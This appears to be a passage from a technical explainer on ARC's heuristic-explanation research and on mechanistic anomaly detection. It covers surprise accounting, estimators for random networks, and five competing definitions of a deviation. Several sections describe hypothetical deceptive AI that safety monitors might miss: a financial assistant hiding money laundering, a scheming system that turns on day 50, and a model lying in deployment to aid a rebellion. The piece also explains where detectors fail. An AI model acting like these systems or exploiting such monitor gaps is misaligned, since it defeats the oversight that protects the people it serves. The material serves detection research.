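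An estimator that accepts any explanation needs a way to tell good explanations from bad ones. ARC proposes surprise accounting, which measures in bits how surprising a behaviour remains given the explanation. The total surprise is this remaining surprise plus the surprise in the explanation itself. The explanation adds to the total whenever it relies on a choice or a match that could have gone otherwise. For example, a match with a one-in-two chance adds one bit.

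ARC's worked example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight inputs. It has 256 possible inputs and returns "true" for all of them. Someone with no explanation would give each of those results a one-in-two chance, so the surprise is 256 bits. Noticing more of the circuit's structure reduces it:

| Explanation | Bits in the explanation | Bits left over | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
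| The last gate is OR, which is usually true | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The NOT gates in the two halves also follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| The AND and OR gates in the two halves are also opposites | 23 | 0 | 23 |

In the last row, the bottom half of the circuit always outputs the opposite of the top half, so one of them must be true and the final OR gate must return "true". Noticing the pattern of NOT gates barely lowers the total, but the full explanation depends on it. A search that kept only immediate improvements could easily discard a step like this.

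By this measure, a lookup table is a good explanation of a network only if nothing shorter explains the network's behaviour. The measure should also penalise the very flexible maps in the previous section, which could match any algorithm to a network, because they contain a great many free choices. ARC considers a network fully understood when the total surprise is no larger than the number of bits of selection that went into choosing its weights.

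### The matching sampling principle

In 2025, ARC set itself a more concrete standard. The usual way to estimate a network's average output is to run it on N random inputs and take the average, which gives an expected squared error equal to the variance of the output divided by N. ARC's matching sampling principle is the conjecture that an estimator with a suitable explanation can always do at least as well. In its first version, the principle holds that every network architecture has an estimator, and every choice of weights has an explanation, such that

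- the explanation is at most a constant multiple of the number of parameters in length;
- the estimator takes at most a constant multiple of the time needed to run the network N times;
- its squared error is no larger than the expected squared error from N random inputs;
- the method is "mechanistic".

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has no formal definition of "mechanistic". Its working rule, given in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), is never to assume that unseen behaviour resembles behaviour already seen. Suppose a network has about a million possible inputs, a rough calculation puts its average output at 0, and the estimator runs the network on 100 inputs and gets 1 each time. A sampling method would estimate the average at about 1. A mechanistic estimator would raise its estimate only to about 0.0001, to account for the 100 cases checked. It can go higher only if it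 receives an explanation of why the output is always 1. The rule also applies to the network's components, so an estimator may not treat two neurons as correlated just because they were correlated in a sample. It may still choose at random which cases to check.

The first version of the principle has a trivial solution. The explanation can simply state the average output, and the estimator can repeat it. To prevent this, ARC divides the input into two parts, a context c and a remainder x. Someone writes the explanation π without knowing the context, then draws c at random, and the estimator has to predict the average output over x for that context. The requirement on the error becomes

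E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² E_c[Var_x[M_θ(c, x)]]

where M is the network, θ is its weights, E means an average, Var means a variance and ε² is 1/N. A context of 100 bits allows about 10³⁰ different questions, so an explanation no larger than the network couldn't list all the answers. The estimator needs to do well only on average over contexts, because a particular context might encode a complicated program that no explanation written beforehand could describe.

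An explanation is of little use if nobody can find it, so ARC has another version of the principle in which a second algorithm monitors training and builds the explanation as training proceeds, taking about as long as training does. If this worked, it would roughly double the computation needed to produce a model.

### Whether every pattern has a reason

The argument for the principle is that a pattern too strong to be chance must have a cause that an explanation could describe. Suppose a circuit with 100 input bits should return "true" half the time, but does so 49% of the time. About 10,000 random inputs would reveal the difference. Perhaps different parts of the circuit reuse the same inputs, which the explanation can describe. Or perhaps only the first ten bits matter, and 49% of their 1,024 combinations happen to give "true". The explanation then only has to state that the other bits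 are irrelevant, and the estimator can check the 1,024 cases itself. If the estimator has time to check only half of those cases, it will do only slightly better than sampling, which is why ARC aims only to match sampling in general.

Timothy Gowers's no-coincidence principle holds that an apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics always has an explanation. *A computational no-coincidence principle*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), turns this into a formal conjecture about reversible circuits, whose inputs can always be recovered from their outputs. The circuits have 3n input bits and 3n output bits. If n is 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros, and for a random circuit roughly a thousand of these should produce outputs that also end in ten zeros. If none did, that would be a remarkable coincidence. ARC conjectures that there is a fast algorithm that would accept a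 reasonably short explanation for every circuit with this property, but would accept no explanation for 99% of random circuits.

In a discussion of *A computational no-coincidence principle*, its author acknowledged that many theoretical computer scientists think the conjecture is false. *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (Dunbar, 2025) proposed wide random neural networks as another setting for it, because their outputs are nearly independent with suitable activation functions. A counterexample in one setting wouldn't settle the question for trained networks, but it would weaken the case for expecting an explanation of every surprising behaviour.

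### Results on random networks

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) began with systems whose parameters are random, since these should contain little structure to explain. By the end of 2025, it had a mechanistic method that was competitive with sampling for estimating how often a random one-layer network outputs only zeros. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* extends the approach to counting solutions of random logic problems and to permanents, which are calculated from grids of numbers.

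*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) presents the main result, which concerns multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), networks in which every neuron in one layer feeds every neuron in the next. The paper's algorithm takes the weights of a particular random network and estimates its average output over normally distributed inputs, without running the network on any of them. It extends covariance propagation to higher-order cumulants, which measure how far the activations depart from a normal distribution.

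The method works because different neurons in a wide random network are only weakly related. If φ is the function that a layer applies to its incoming values Z, and those values are normally distributed, then

Cov[φ(Zᵢ), φ(Zⱼ)] = Σₖ (1/k!) aₖ(i) aₖ(j) Cov[Zᵢ, Zⱼ]ᵏ

where the sum runs over k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the coefficients aₖ depend on φ and on each neuron's average and variance. For two different neurons, the covariance is typically on the order of 1 divided by the square root of the width. At a width of 256 that is about 1/16, so its powers shrink quickly and the algorithm can drop the later terms. But a neuron's covariance with itself doesn't shrink in this way, so the algorithm has to treat repeated neurons separately. When Wu and colleagues removed this adjustment and a related one, wider networks no longer gave smaller errors.

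For networks 256 neurons wide with two hidden layers, the best versions had a squared error about 1,000 times smaller than sampling with the same number of operations. With four hidden layers, the error was 10 to 100 times smaller. With eight, the versions that tracked cumulants up to the fourth order did worse than sampling. Wu and colleagues also proved that, for any fixed depth and a small enough target error, their best algorithm is faster than sampling by a factor proportional to the width. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, while most of the experiments used ReLU, which replaces negative values with 0.

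The advantage was greatest for rare events. In a test on networks with four hidden layers, the researchers estimated the chance that a value inside the network exceeded 3, using about as much computation as running 5,695 random inputs. A sample of that size will usually contain no events much rarer than one in 5,695, so sampling is useless for estimating their probability. The algorithm's typical error was under 30% for events 100 times rarer than one in 5,695, and it beat the alternatives for events up to nearly 10,000 times rarer.

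These comparisons count arithmetic operations. The Alignment Research Center (ARC)'s *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* acknowledges that the algorithms often take longer than sampling in practice, because nobody has optimised the code for the hardware. ARC has since opened a public contest to improve the algorithms, with at least $100,000 in prizes (*Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*).

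### Results on trained networks

Every network in practical use has been trained, and training creates the structure that an explanation is supposed to capture. ARC compares its result on random networks to the base case of a proof by induction. The harder inductive step would be to update the explanation after each step of training. Cumulant propagation assumes that the largest departures from a normal distribution are the simplest ones, but in a trained network a few complicated ones may matter more, and the explanation would have to identify them.

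In 2025, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) also studied networks with one very wide hidden layer in which training changes only the final weights. ARC had a way to record the relevant structure but had not finished the algorithm that would turn this record into an estimate. ARC's *AlgZoo* (January 2026) instead tries to explain some very small trained networks by hand. Each network reads a list of numbers and gives the position of the second largest.

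| Parameters | Numbers in the list | Accuracy | What the researchers achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | about 99.99% | A full explanation, with about 40 bits of surprise |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | An estimate about as efficient as sampling, and a more or less full explanation |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | An account of a few neurons, but no competitive estimate |

For the smallest network, the researchers divided the possible inputs into six regions and showed why its answer was nearly always right in each. Most of the surprise came from two pairs of numbers that had to match to within about one part in 2,000. This approach can't scale far because the number of regions grows exponentially with the length of the calculation.

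In a network with 432 parameters, researchers found neurons that tracked the largest number so far, and others that tracked the largest number when one position was left out. They then built a larger network by hand that used this idea throughout, and it reached 99% accuracy. But they couldn't match most of the trained network's neurons to those in their own version, so they hadn't shown that the trained network used the same algorithm. ARC wrote that matching sampling on the trained network would be a major breakthrough, though a frontier language model has billions of times as many parameters. In June 2026, ARC said that it did not yet fully understand any non-trivial case of describing structure to an estimator.

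### The dispute over finding explanations

Paul Christiano, who returned to ARC in 2026 as its executive director, describes the programme as two bets. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. He points out that when a simple simulation in mathematics or physics gives a surprising result, people have almost always worked out why. The second bet is that finding an explanation isn't much harder than finding the behaviour it explains. Mathematicians have discovered and explained thousands of patterns by hand. Training finds much more complicated patterns automatically, and Christiano hopes that a similar process could explain them. He gives this less than even odds. He thinks ARC has about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete.

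David Matolcsi, who worked on the theory at ARC until January 2025, is more pessimistic. He notes that mathematicians have used heuristic arguments for a very long time without anyone creating a formal language for them. His greatest concern is that some of what a network does has no explanation within it. A language model writes "Obama" after "Barack" because those words occurred together in its training data, and its weights don't contain the historical reasons why they did. Anyone explaining the network has to take such facts as given. If they could also take it as given that the model behaves well when asked to, their explanation would not show whether the good behaviour was a pretence.

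Matolcsi also doubts that a search for explanations would target the right things. A model might know that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without knowing that gravity explains both. A search that rewarded deeper explanations might run out of time trying to rediscover Newton's theory, which the model never used, before reaching anything relevant to deception. When he left, ARC hoped to solve this with a measure of which facts were most important to explain, but had no clear plan for constructing one.

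Christiano replies that the programme has changed. ARC now aims to explain everything that follows from the computation alone, and to accept facts as given only when they concern the outside data. For instance, a good estimator should work out how much losing a queen hurts a chess program's chances without taking the queen's value as given. He also thinks the search no longer has to identify what is important. A single explanation, about as large as the network, would describe all the structure that training put into the network, and the estimator would work through the unstructured details when a question required them.

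Christiano argues that "the model always behaves well" is about as complicated a fact as the model itself, so a search that prefers simple facts would not accept it as given. This reply makes the programme easier to test, because ARC can no longer excuse a failure on a purely mathematical task by calling the behaviour a fact about the world. It also makes the programme's task larger, and the results so far don't show that the task is possible even for a trained network with a few hundred parameters.

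An estimator still has to learn about real data from examples, because nobody can deduce from a model's weights how often, for instance, people will ask it for help with homework. ARC considers this acceptable because training may have shaped the model to look good to its developers, while nothing has shaped the outside world in that way. This distinction is becoming less clear as more of the text given to models is written by other models. Sampling would still show how often each kind of input occurs, but ARC could no longer assume that nothing had optimised those inputs to mislead people. Filtering out text written by models might help, if developers could identify it reliably.

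A model's success can also depend on tools such as a search engine or a program that runs code. Matolcsi asks how an explanation drawn from the weights could account for whether those tools work. Christiano proposes learning facts about the tools from data, such as that a calculator returns correct results, and then explaining the model's performance given those facts. ARC plans to test this once it can explain networks in purely mathematical settings.

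Even if ARC succeeds, its methods might not work on models that already exist. Wu and colleagues expect that an estimator for a trained network will probably need a record of how training changed the weights. A developer with only the finished model might therefore be unable to produce the explanation, and would have to build a baseline from observable activations and circuits instead.

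## What counts as a deviation

Anyone using any baseline has to decide which departures from it matter. Researchers have proposed at least five definitions of a deviation, and these lead to different conclusions even for a tiny circuit that anyone can understand completely.

Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, describes a circuit that takes three whole numbers, a, b and c. It computes max(a, b) and max(b, c), and outputs 1 if they are equal. Usually they are equal because b is at least as large as both a and c, so both maxima are b, as with 20, 70, 30. Much more rarely, a and c are equal and both larger than b, as with 70, 20, 70.

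If each number is equally likely to be anything from 1 to 100, the circuit outputs 1 for 343,300 of the million possible inputs. The usual reason accounts for 338,350 of these (about 98.56%) and the rare one for 4,950 (about 1.44%). The rare reason is just a different, harmless way of arriving at the same output.

### Unlikely activations

The simplest definition is statistical and doesn't require knowing what the network is computing. Researchers record the activations h(x) on the trusted set, fit a probability model p to them, and count a new input as a deviation if −log p(h(x)) is above a threshold. They often use a normal distribution, which amounts to scoring each input by its Mahalanobis distance, a measure of how far its activations are from the trusted average relative to the usual spread.

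This definition fails on the circuit if the detector receives only the two maxima. The inputs 70, 20, 70 and 20, 70, 30 both produce maxima of 70 and 70, but the circuit gets those values in different ways.

In *Heuristic Arguments*, a talk for the research organisation FAR.AI, Neyman (2023) gave two further objections. One is that a simple outlier detector treats every direction in the space of activations as equally important, though some directions influence the model's behaviour much more than others. Suppose two activations each vary by about 1 on the trusted set, but only the first affects the output. The detector will rate a run in which the second reaches 5 as much more unusual than a run in which the first reaches 2, even though only the first can change what the model does.

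The other objection is that a run may be anomalous because of a complicated function of its activations. Neyman mentions the product of three activations as a feature that might matter. Suppose each of three activations is always 1 or −1, and their product is always 1 on the trusted set. The possible trusted patterns are (1, 1, 1), (1, −1, −1), (−1, 1, −1) and (−1, −1, 1). If these are equally common, each activation averages 0 and no two of them are correlated. A normal distribution fitted to this data will therefore give (−1, −1, −1) the same score as the four trusted patterns, even though its product is −1, which never occurs in the trusted set.

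A richer probability model would catch this. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, suggest that a heuristic explanation could be a sophisticated model of a network's activations. They would train it so that its descriptions of neighbouring layers are consistent and together explain a chosen behaviour. Activations that are unlikely under such a model would be much better evidence of a changed mechanism, but building one requires most of the work of explaining the network. They don't yet have a class of models that is rich enough.

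### A replaced causal mechanism

Suhr and colleagues define a mechanistic anomaly as the replacement of one rule in a causal model. They contrast it with a measurement anomaly, in which the process runs normally but a recorded value is wrong. In a hypothetical industrial plant, the pressure should be twice the valve setting and the flow should be one more than the pressure. With the valve at 5, the pressure should be 10 and the flow 11. If the pressure gauge shows 4 but the flow is still 11, the gauge is probably faulty. If the flow is 5 instead, the pressure really has fallen and has reduced the flow.

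In symbols, the true value of variable j is

Xⱼ* = (1 − Zⱼ) fⱼ(causes of j, noise) + Zⱼ Oⱼ

where fⱼ is the usual rule. Zⱼ is 0 when that rule operates and 1 when an outside value Oⱼ replaces its result. A measurement anomaly leaves Xⱼ* alone and replaces only the recorded value. At the last step of a process, such as the flow in this plant, there is nothing downstream to check, so the two kinds of anomaly look the same. When several accounts fit the data, the method prefers the one with the fewest failures.

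This definition is about the processes that produce data and needs some adapting to apply inside a neural network. A deployed network's weights usually stay fixed, so the same rules govern its individual activations on every run, and none of them is ever replaced. A rule can fail only in a simpler description of the network, such as the causal model of the three-digit adder, in which S should be the sum of the first two digits.

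In the earlier example, the monitor read S as 5 instead of 17 for the digits 9, 8 and 7. An answer of 12 would have meant that the network had used the wrong sum. Since the answer was correct, either the monitor misread S or the network computed the answer without using S. If we prefer the explanation with the fewest failures, we will favour a misreading, because the alternative requires both the rule for S and the rule for the answer to fail. This preference is reasonable for machinery, whose parts tend to break separately. But training can change several steps of a network together, so a safety monitor built on this preference could dismiss real deviations as misreadings.

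Suhr and colleagues also assume that the replacement value doesn't depend on the variable's usual causes. They considered rules in which it does, but rare anomalies provide too few examples to estimate such rules. In a network, an abnormal mechanism will often still respond systematically to the input, and one regular enough to be useful to an attacker might fit this assumption poorly.

Under the definition, the input 70, 20, 70 doesn't count as a deviation either. The circuit computes two maxima and compares them, as it does for every other input. All its rules hold, and only the reason they lead to 1 is different.

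### An output that the usual explanation doesn't cover

To distinguish the circuit's two reasons for outputting 1, Neyman uses a heuristic estimator, as in the previous section. Let π be a proof that the circuit outputs 1 whenever b is at least as large as a and c. Given π and the input 20, 70, 30, a good estimator should return 1. Given π and the input 70, 20, 70, it should return something close to 0, because π contains nothing about a and c being equal. The circuit outputs 1 on this second input, and the gap between the estimate and the output identifies the deviation.

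Christiano and colleagues extend this to trained networks. Let M be the network and L its loss, a number that is low when the network does well by its training standard. Researchers would look for an explanation Π that makes the estimate

G(average of L(x, M(x)) over the trusted inputs | Π)

correctly low. Without any explanation, the estimator should expect the network to do as badly as an untrained one, so a low estimate means that Π has captured why the network does well. For a new input x* on which the loss is also low, they then compute G(L(x*, M(x*)) | Π). If this estimate is low too, the usual reasons explain the good result. If it is high, the network has done well for some other reason, and x* counts as a mechanistic anomaly.

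Neyman gives the example of an AI financial assistant that is rewarded for making a profit if its actions pass a legality check. In the trusted cases, it makes good trades. Later, it launders money and hides this well enough to pass the check. The reward is high in both cases, but an explanation that relies on good trades shouldn't predict a high reward for laundering.

Under this definition, a detector can also flag a plan that hasn't yet been carried out. Filan asked Mark Xu about an AI system that checks the date every day, behaves well before day 50, and intends to seize power after that. Xu supposed that training covered only the first 40 days. Any explanation of the system's good behaviour throughout training would have to include the fact that the date check always gave the same result. On day 50 the result changes, so the explanation no longer applies, and a detector could raise an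 alarm without anyone knowing what the system was about to do. By contrast, a causal model that already included the date check would show no broken rule. Xu acknowledged that his approach would flag too much, since a harmless system might also treat the year as a constant until the calendar changed.

David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, doubts that "the usual reason" has a clear meaning. He argues in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* that a scheming model always does whatever will bring it more power in the long run, so its good behaviour in training and its betrayal in deployment would have the same explanation. Using a narrower explanation would separate the two, but might also trigger an alarm in every slightly unfamiliar situation. He sees no reason why there must be a suitable level of narrowness in between.

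Xu's treatment of the date check offers a partial answer. To explain the model's good behaviour in training, "the model seeks power" must be combined with the fact that betrayal would not have succeeded there. That fact no longer holds once the model has a chance to betray successfully. But this works only if the search for an explanation finds one that detailed.

### Allowing for bad reasons in the trusted set

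An explanation of a model's normal behaviour can include too much. Even if nobody tampered with the cameras in any of the trusted cases, there may have been a small chance of tampering under the conditions that produced them. The best explanation of why the diamond appears safe would then include tampering as one of the reasons, and a detector would treat tampering as explained.

Christiano and Xu's procedure, which the Alignment Research Center published with its original account of the detection problem, deals with this by considering explanations that leave something out. It has four steps:

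1. Explain the behaviour on the trusted set as the result of a collection of reasons.
2. Choose a number ε that is larger than the share of the behaviour for which bad reasons could be responsible.
3. Consider every sub-explanation, meaning every selection of those reasons, that still accounts for at least 1 − ε of the behaviour. Any of these might be the full set of good reasons.
4. For a new input, find the sub-explanation among these that accounts for the least of the behaviour. If it fails to explain the output, flag the input.

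In the simplest case there are N separate reasons, and reason k produces the behaviour with probability pₖ. The score of an input x is then

score(x) = min over S of [share of the behaviour on x that S explains]

where S ranges over the sets of reasons whose probabilities add up to at least (1 − ε)(p₁ + … + p_N). A low score is suspicious. The procedure is deliberately pessimistic, because it flags an input if there is any plausible way of dividing good reasons from bad that puts this input's reason on the bad side. Nobody has to know which reasons are bad, only roughly how common they could be.

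The circuit has two reasons for outputting 1, so there are only three selections to consider: the usual reason, the rare reason, or both. The rare reason by itself covers 1.44% of the behaviour and never qualifies. The outcome depends on whether the usual reason qualifies by itself:

| ε | Share to be covered | Selections that qualify | 20, 70, 30 | 70, 20, 70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 98% | Usual reason alone; both reasons | Normal | Flagged |
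| 1% | 99% | Both reasons | Normal | Normal |

At 2%, the usual reason covers the required share, and it doesn't explain why 70, 20, 70 gives 1. At 1%, the usual reason falls just short, so the only qualifying explanation also includes the rare reason, and nothing the circuit does can then raise an alarm.

Operators have to choose ε based on what they know about how people assembled the trusted set, because the procedure can't infer from the data how much of the behaviour is bad. If they believe that less than 1% of the behaviour has bad causes when the true figure is 1.44%, they will miss all the cases with bad causes.

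### When normal behaviour has many small causes

A larger ε catches more bad reasons but also lets the procedure discard more good ones. Suppose a more detailed explanation of the same circuit splits the usual reason into 100 smaller ones by the value of b. One of these, "b is 50, and a and c are no larger", accounts for 2,500 of the 343,300 cases, or 0.73%. With ε at 2%, a sub-explanation can omit this reason and still cover more than 99% of the behaviour, so the procedure flags the ordinary input 10, 50, 20.

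The same thing happens for every value of b up to 82. The procedure now flags 55% of the inputs that give 1 for the usual reason. A smaller ε helps only a little, because it has to stay above 1.44% to catch the cases where a equals c, if those still count as a single reason. Even at that level, the procedure flags every ordinary input in which b is 70 or less, which is about a third of ordinary inputs. Neither the circuit nor its behaviour has changed. The false alarms come entirely from how the explanation divides the behaviour into reasons.

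If each input counted as a separate reason, the procedure would flag everything. Christiano therefore requires that choosing a sub-explanation be like picking terms from a sum, not like training a classifier that can arbitrarily label any case good or bad. Neyman similarly warns about searching anew, for each input, for features that explain the trusted behaviour but not that input, since enough searching could make any input look anomalous.

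Christiano gives the example of a model with a billion equally important kinds of object permanence (the expectation that things stay where they are). If ε is one in a billion, the procedure can discard any one of them, so it can't distinguish that kind of permanence from tampering. Large language models may well work more like this than like the original circuit, since they seem to combine a great many narrow rules of thumb.

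One remedy is to make ε smaller, which requires a cleaner trusted set. Christiano also suggests asking the AI system for a range of plans whose reasons for success occur in roughly their normal proportions. The circuit illustrates why this would help. An explanation that discards 2% of the behaviour still covers roughly 98% of a batch of 1,000 ordinary inputs, even with the finer division by the value of b, but it can fail to cover any of a batch of 1,000 inputs like 70, 20, 70. However, a monitor that has to approve or block each request as it arrives can't wait for a batch.

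Christiano considers these false alarms mild and manageable. He worries more about benign novelty, such as an AI system's first successful defence against a robber when the trusted set contains no robberies.

### A computation that no trusted example shares

Keenan and colleagues compare a new input directly with trusted examples, without writing an explanation, and ask whether any of those examples can account for the model's output. Two inputs count as sharing a mechanism if small changes to the model's weights affect its performance on both similarly. For an ordinary picture of an aeroplane, changing the weights that respond to wings should affect the model's answer much as it does for trusted pictures of aeroplanes. If the model answers "airplane" because of a checkerboard trigger, the same change may make little difference.

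To measure this, they adapt influence functions, which trace a model's behaviour to particular examples. In its basic form, their score for a new input x is

score(x) = average over trusted z of corr[ℓ(z; w), ℓ(x, ŷ; w)]

where w stands for slightly altered versions of the weights, ℓ is the loss, corr is the correlation across those versions, and ŷ is the answer that the original model gave. A low score suggests an anomaly. Using the model's own answer means that nobody has to know the correct one, and the score reflects what the model did instead of what it should have done.

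If a single matching example were enough for an input to count as normal, one bad example in the trusted set could make every later case of the same kind count as normal too. Among 1,000 random inputs for which the circuit outputs 1, about 14 would have a equal to c and b smaller, so 70, 20, 70 would easily match one of them. An average over all 1,000 would give those 14 little weight, but it would also give a low score to a legitimate input from a small category. For image classifiers, Keenan and colleagues got better results by averaging within each class and taking the highest class average, since a normal picture of a cat has to resemble only the other cats. Deciding how large a group must be before an input that resembles it counts as normal is much like choosing ε.

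This definition requires little more than a small trusted set and access to the model's weights and gradients. Keenan and colleagues tested it mainly on backdoors. They also found early evidence that it detects adversarial images, which someone has altered to cause a mistake, and images from outside the model's usual range. Detecting images outside the usual range isn't clearly a success, because a model can process an unfamiliar image with its normal mechanism.

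A model can also use the same weights for different reasons. Filan's scheming system would use much of the same planning machinery on day 3 and on day 50. If the date check involved only a few weights, the overlap might hide the important difference between the two days.

### A departure from a trusted reference model

Under the last definition, the standard is what another model would do, not a description of what is normal. Suppose a developer has a slow model that people trust, perhaps because it reasons at length in a way they can check. The developer trains a fast model to do the same task and finds that the two nearly always agree. But the fast model might behave well only until it detects that it is in deployment. A deviation is any case where the fast model's answer differs from the one the slow model would give.

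ARC calls this setting safe distillation and has often worked on it first because the reference makes an anomaly well defined. Researchers don't have to decide whether an unusual defence of the diamond happens for "the same reason" as before. They can also run the slow model afterwards to check whether a detector was right, which none of the other definitions allows.

The difficulty is to detect a disagreement without running the slow model every time, since that would remove the benefit of having a fast one. Checking a random 1% of requests would miss 99% of isolated failures. Christiano and colleagues instead propose finding an explanation Π of why the fast model f and the slow model s usually give similar outputs. Formally, Π should lead the estimator to a correctly low value for the average of ‖f(x) − s(x)‖², the squared distance between the outputs. For a new input x*, the estimator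 would then compute

G(s(x*) | Π, all the intermediate values that f computed on x*)

This is an estimate of the slow model's answer from the fast model's internals. If the usual reason for agreement still holds, the estimate should be close to f(x*). If the fast model has worked out the right answer but given a different one, the estimate may reveal this.

Matolcsi agrees that this could work in principle. The fast model learned to solve the same problems, so the information needed to predict the slow model's answer may be somewhere inside it. But he objects that nobody knows how to use the slow model to find that information. ARC's rough plan was to look for parts of the two models that play equivalent roles, but he thinks such parts may not exist.

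Matolcsi's example is chess. The trusted model could be minimax, which takes exponential time because it follows every possible line of play, assuming that both sides always choose their best move. The fast model could be a neural network that plays very well. The two often choose the same move, but the network doesn't examine every line of play, and Matolcsi can't imagine matching its activations to steps in the search. Without such a match, it is unclear how an explanation would show that the network was deliberately choosing a bad move. He expects similar trouble when the fast model answers in a single pass through its layers and the slow one writes out a long chain of reasoning.

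An explanation might not need to match the two models part by part. If the chess network internally estimates how good each move is, and these estimates are usually close to the results of the full search, a detector could check whether the network plays the move it rates highest. However, someone would still have to explain why the estimates are accurate and show that they remain accurate in new positions, which is most of the original problem. A trusted reference therefore makes a deviation easier to define but not much easier to detect.

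A reference also changes what the detector looks for. A slow program that compared the two maxima would output 1 for 70, 20, 70, so a fast model that also output 1 would not be deviating, whatever its reason for the answer. This is enough if only the answers matter, but it would miss a fast model that gives the right answer for a reason that will later fail. The detector would also flag answers better than the reference's, which limits how far the fast model can improve on the slow program.

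For large models, developers can already use the definitions based on activation statistics or on comparisons with trusted examples. The definition based on explanations comes closest to the idea of a change in the reason for a model's behaviour, but it depends on tools that don't yet exist for large models.

| What counts as a deviation | What it requires | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
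| Activations that are unlikely under the trusted set | Recorded activations and a probability model of them | Mechanisms that produce unusual activations | Mechanisms that produce ordinary activations, and patterns that the probability model can't represent |
| A replaced causal mechanism | A causal model of the normal process, matched to parts of the network | Broken rules, most clearly when they affect later steps | Rare reasons that follow the usual rules, and anything outside the causal model |
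| An output that the usual explanation doesn't cover | A formal explanation of the trusted behaviour, and a limit ε on the share of bad reasons | New or rare reasons for a familiar output | Bad reasons responsible for more than ε of the trusted behaviour |
| A computation that no trusted example shares | Access to the weights and a small trusted set | Backdoors and, on early evidence, adversarial and unfamiliar images | Bad behaviour that relies on much the same weights as trusted behaviour |
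| A departure from a trusted reference model | A slow model that people trust and, to avoid running it each time, an explanation of why the two agree | Answers that the reference would not give | Bad reasons for an answer that the reference would also give, and the reference's own mistakes |

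## Whether unusual processing is a sign of harm

Each of these definitions picks out runs that differ from some standard, but a run can differ and still be harmless, like the rare reason in Neyman's circuit. An operator who relies on a detector for safety has to accept four further premises:

1. The trusted set contains only good behaviour.
2. Harmful behaviour would come from a different mechanism.
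3. The detector would notice the difference.
4. Harmless behaviour rarely comes from a mechanism that the detector would flag.

The detector can miss harm if any of the first three is false, and it raises false alarms if the last is false. Filan summarised the argument to Mark Xu as the assumption that something bad happens roughly if and only if the model uses an anomalous mechanism. Xu agreed, and said the central issue was catching the bad behaviour without also ruling out much of the good.

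### Whether the trusted set is clean

Keenan and colleagues assume that the trusted set is clean. Researchers can ensure this in an artificial test. One of the datasets in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* consists of short Python programs in which a protector and a robber act on a vault, a list that initially contains a diamond. Three measurements then check the contents for shine, hardness and a printed description. The researchers wrote 29 easy templates for actions and 76 hard ones. They built the trusted set from only the easy templates, which never make a missing diamond look present.

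For a real system, they suggest taking the trusted set from early in training, when the model is still imitating human demonstrations. At that stage people understand what the model is doing and can rule out tampering, which may no longer be possible once training starts to reward results. Xu would start even earlier, with a network whose weights are still random. Such a network can't act coherently enough to hack every sensor, so if the diamond appears safe, it is safe. Researchers could then ask whether the diamond appears safe under the trained model for the same reason, although Xu admitted that he didn't quite know how this would work.

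A set drawn from simple cases or an early stage of training also leaves out most of what a capable model will later do. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*, David Matolcsi writes that it is probably impossible to collect a set that is both diverse enough and free of misaligned behaviour. A model that was only pretending to be good might already have done small subversive things that nobody noticed. Christiano's procedure with ε allows for a small share of such behaviour.

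### Whether harm has its own mechanism

*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) provides some evidence that language models use a separate mechanism to write dangerous content on request. The researchers identified the weights behind four abilities: writing harmful responses, refusing harmful requests, explaining why a request is harmful, and detecting that it is. They then removed each set and measured the effect on the other three abilities. The four sets overlapped very little. Removing the weights for harmful writing sharply reduced it and left the other abilities mostly intact. Training the model on harmful examples then largely restored the harmful writing, so the model had kept much of the underlying knowledge.

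This evidence is encouraging for monitors meant to detect harmful text. It is much weaker evidence that a monitor could detect a model acting against its developers, because the model might do so entirely through ordinary steps, such as editing a file or sending an email.

Some harm also depends on facts outside the model. A commenter on *Returning to ARC*, Paul Christiano's 2026 account of the Alignment Research Center's plans, points out that following an instruction literally can be helpful in one setting and negligent in another. The model's computation might be much the same in both. A model can also make an honest mistake by applying its normal mechanism to a new situation. Christiano worries less about these mistakes, because developers can train the model on the new data once they notice them.

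Even where the mechanisms differ, a detector may miss the difference. Johnston and colleagues tested their detectors on models deliberately trained to have two mechanisms, and the detectors separated normal from anomalous cases well on some tasks but not all.

### The model that turns for its usual reason

Matolcsi's scheming model is the most direct challenge to the idea that harmful behaviour has its own mechanism. The model seeks power throughout, so it betrays people for the same reason that it once behaved well.

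Christiano's answer, in his 2022 post for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), concerns what makes the model's answers vary. He imagines a model that is trained to predict videos but wants the world to contain as many paperclips as possible. In training, it concludes that it must predict accurately to survive. Once deployed, it gives false predictions to help a robot rebellion. It has the same goal and uses the same parts of the network throughout. But its answers in deployment vary with its strategy, whereas in training they vary only with its beliefs about the world, because its decision to report those beliefs honestly stays fixed.

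In the discussion of the Alignment Research Center post, Vikrant Varma objected that deceptive reasoning could still be one of the causes of the model's answers in training, so the normal explanation would include it. Christiano replied that a narrower explanation could leave it out. On the trusted set, the model always reaches the same conclusion about whether to tell the truth. Researchers could therefore replace that conclusion with a constant, "tell the truth", and still account for the trusted behaviour. The constant gives the wrong prediction as soon as the model lies:

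| Case | What the model believes | Its decision | Its answer | Answer expected if it always tells the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted | The diamond will stay | Tell the truth | "Safe" | "Safe" |
| Trusted | A robber will take it | Tell the truth | "Stolen" | "Stolen" |
| Deployed | A robber will take it | Lie | "Safe" | "Stolen" |

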